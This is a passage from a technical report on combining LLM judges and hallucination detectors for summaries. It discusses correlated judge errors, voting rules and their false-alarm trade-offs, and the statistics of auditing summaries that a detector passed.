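| One detector | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Flag if most flag | 22 | 23 | 25 |
| Flag if any flags | 3 | 20 | 244 |

Flagging whenever at least one detector votes to flag gives the fewest misses, while requiring a majority vote gives the fewest false alarms. However, the first rule loses most of its benefit when the detectors share a blind spot. Compared with a single detector, it adds about 6 false alarms for each miss it prevents when the detectors' errors are independent, and about 15 when they share a blind spot.

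#### How independent the judges are

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one short text implied, contradicted or was neutral to another. This task is similar to checking a summary sentence against its source. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people.

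If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

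Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different companies and 0.44 between models from the same company. Having the judges write out their reasoning made their errors slightly more alike.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors probably come from ambiguous pairs, because at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. But on those 179 clearer pairs, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 votes.

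#### Votes on summaries

FaithJudge shows a similar limit. A majority vote of Qwen-2.5 72B, Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-4o reached 80.7% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, slightly above the 79.5% GPT-4o reached alone. o3-mini alone reached 84.0%, but adding it to the vote lowered the vote's accuracy to 80.2%. The three weaker judges could outvote o3-mini when it was right.

Voting worked better with judges of similar accuracy. On RAGTruth's summaries, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick individually scored between 82.7% and 84.9%, and their majority vote scored 88.0%. The vote also beat the best single judge on two of the three other datasets tested, by 0.7 and 1.5 points. Running three judges costs more than running one, and Tamber and colleagues chose o3-mini alone for their leaderboard.

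Different kinds of detectors can also miss the same errors if they receive the same incomplete source. Faujdar and Kadvani averaged the scores of an entailment model and a program that measures text similarity. This combination was their best detector on answers to questions, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.873. On summaries, no method scored above 0.574 in the main test, which cut off long sources.

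#### The price of flagging on any vote

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) gives figures for this trade-off, although for answers to questions rather than summaries. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease without seeing the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against guideline passages retrieved in four ways. A manual audit of the flags found 160 distinct claims, and a doctor confirmed 59 of them as hallucinations.

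| Rule | Hallucinations caught, of 59 | Other claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any of the four versions flags | 59 | 101 |
| Flag if at least three flag | 38 | 37 |

Flagging a claim on any vote caught 21 more hallucinations but also flagged 64 more claims that were not hallucinations, or about three for each extra hallucination caught. The audit covered only claims that at least one version had flagged, so the score of 59 out of 59 does not mean the sensitivity was 100%.

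Running the same system repeatedly also helped. The system found 36% to 41% of the 59 hallucinations in a single run, depending on how it retrieved passages, and 71% to 80% in three runs combined. The gain may be smaller for a fixed summary, because each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so some hallucinations may have been absent from some runs.

False alarms can cause new errors if software acts on them without a person's approval. Masimov and colleagues' system rewrote every claim it flagged and turned 15 correct claims into errors. Checking each flag a second time, as Lin and colleagues suggest for peer reviews, could prevent some of these errors.

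### Auditing summaries that passed

Tests on labelled data predict how many hallucinations a detector will miss, but the only direct way to observe misses in use is to have people check summaries that the detector passed. An auditor draws a random sample of these summaries, compares each with its full source, and records the share that are unfaithful. The auditor should not see the detector's scores, because they could influence the verdict.

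Suppose a company wants to show that no more than 2% of the summaries its detector passes are unfaithful. If the true share were 2%, a random sample of n summaries would contain no unfaithful ones with probability 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

n > log 0.05 / log 0.98 = 148.3

so if an auditor checks 149 summaries and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the share is below 2%. At five minutes per summary, this takes about 12 hours. Larger samples leave room for some errors:

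| Unfaithful summaries found | Sample needed to show a share below 2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |

The company should choose the sample size in advance, because adding summaries until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level. It also needs a true share well below 2% to have a good chance of success, because even at 1%, a sample of 149 would be free of errors only 22% of the time.

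The sample size does not depend on how many summaries the company produces, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which describes audits of companies that run language models, uses the same formula with an allowance for imperfect checks. If auditors notice only a proportion d of the errors, the formula becomes

n > log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.02 × d)

With auditors who notice half of the errors, the sample doubles to 299.

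A detector can have a high miss rate even when few of the summaries it passes are unfaithful. Suppose it checks 10,000 summaries and flags 1,000, of which 400 are unfaithful. If 2% of the other 9,000 are unfaithful, it has missed 180 of 580 unfaithful summaries, or 31%. Estimating the miss rate therefore requires checking samples of both the flagged and the passed summaries.

An audit can find more errors with the same amount of work by focusing on cases where detectors disagree. Masimov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to recheck 300 claims that their system had accepted, and it rejected 11. A doctor then reviewed those 11 and 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 rejected claims were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 (2.2%).

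Such a sample contains too many disputed claims to represent the whole, so each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

(289/300) × 2.2% + (11/300) × 27.3% ≈ 3.2%

Simply counting five errors in 100 claims would have given 5%. The estimate is rough because there were so few errors, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. The two errors in the random group show why an audit should check more than the disputed cases. If that group's error rate is typical, about six of the 289 claims that both models accepted were wrong, twice as many as among the 11 they disagreed on.
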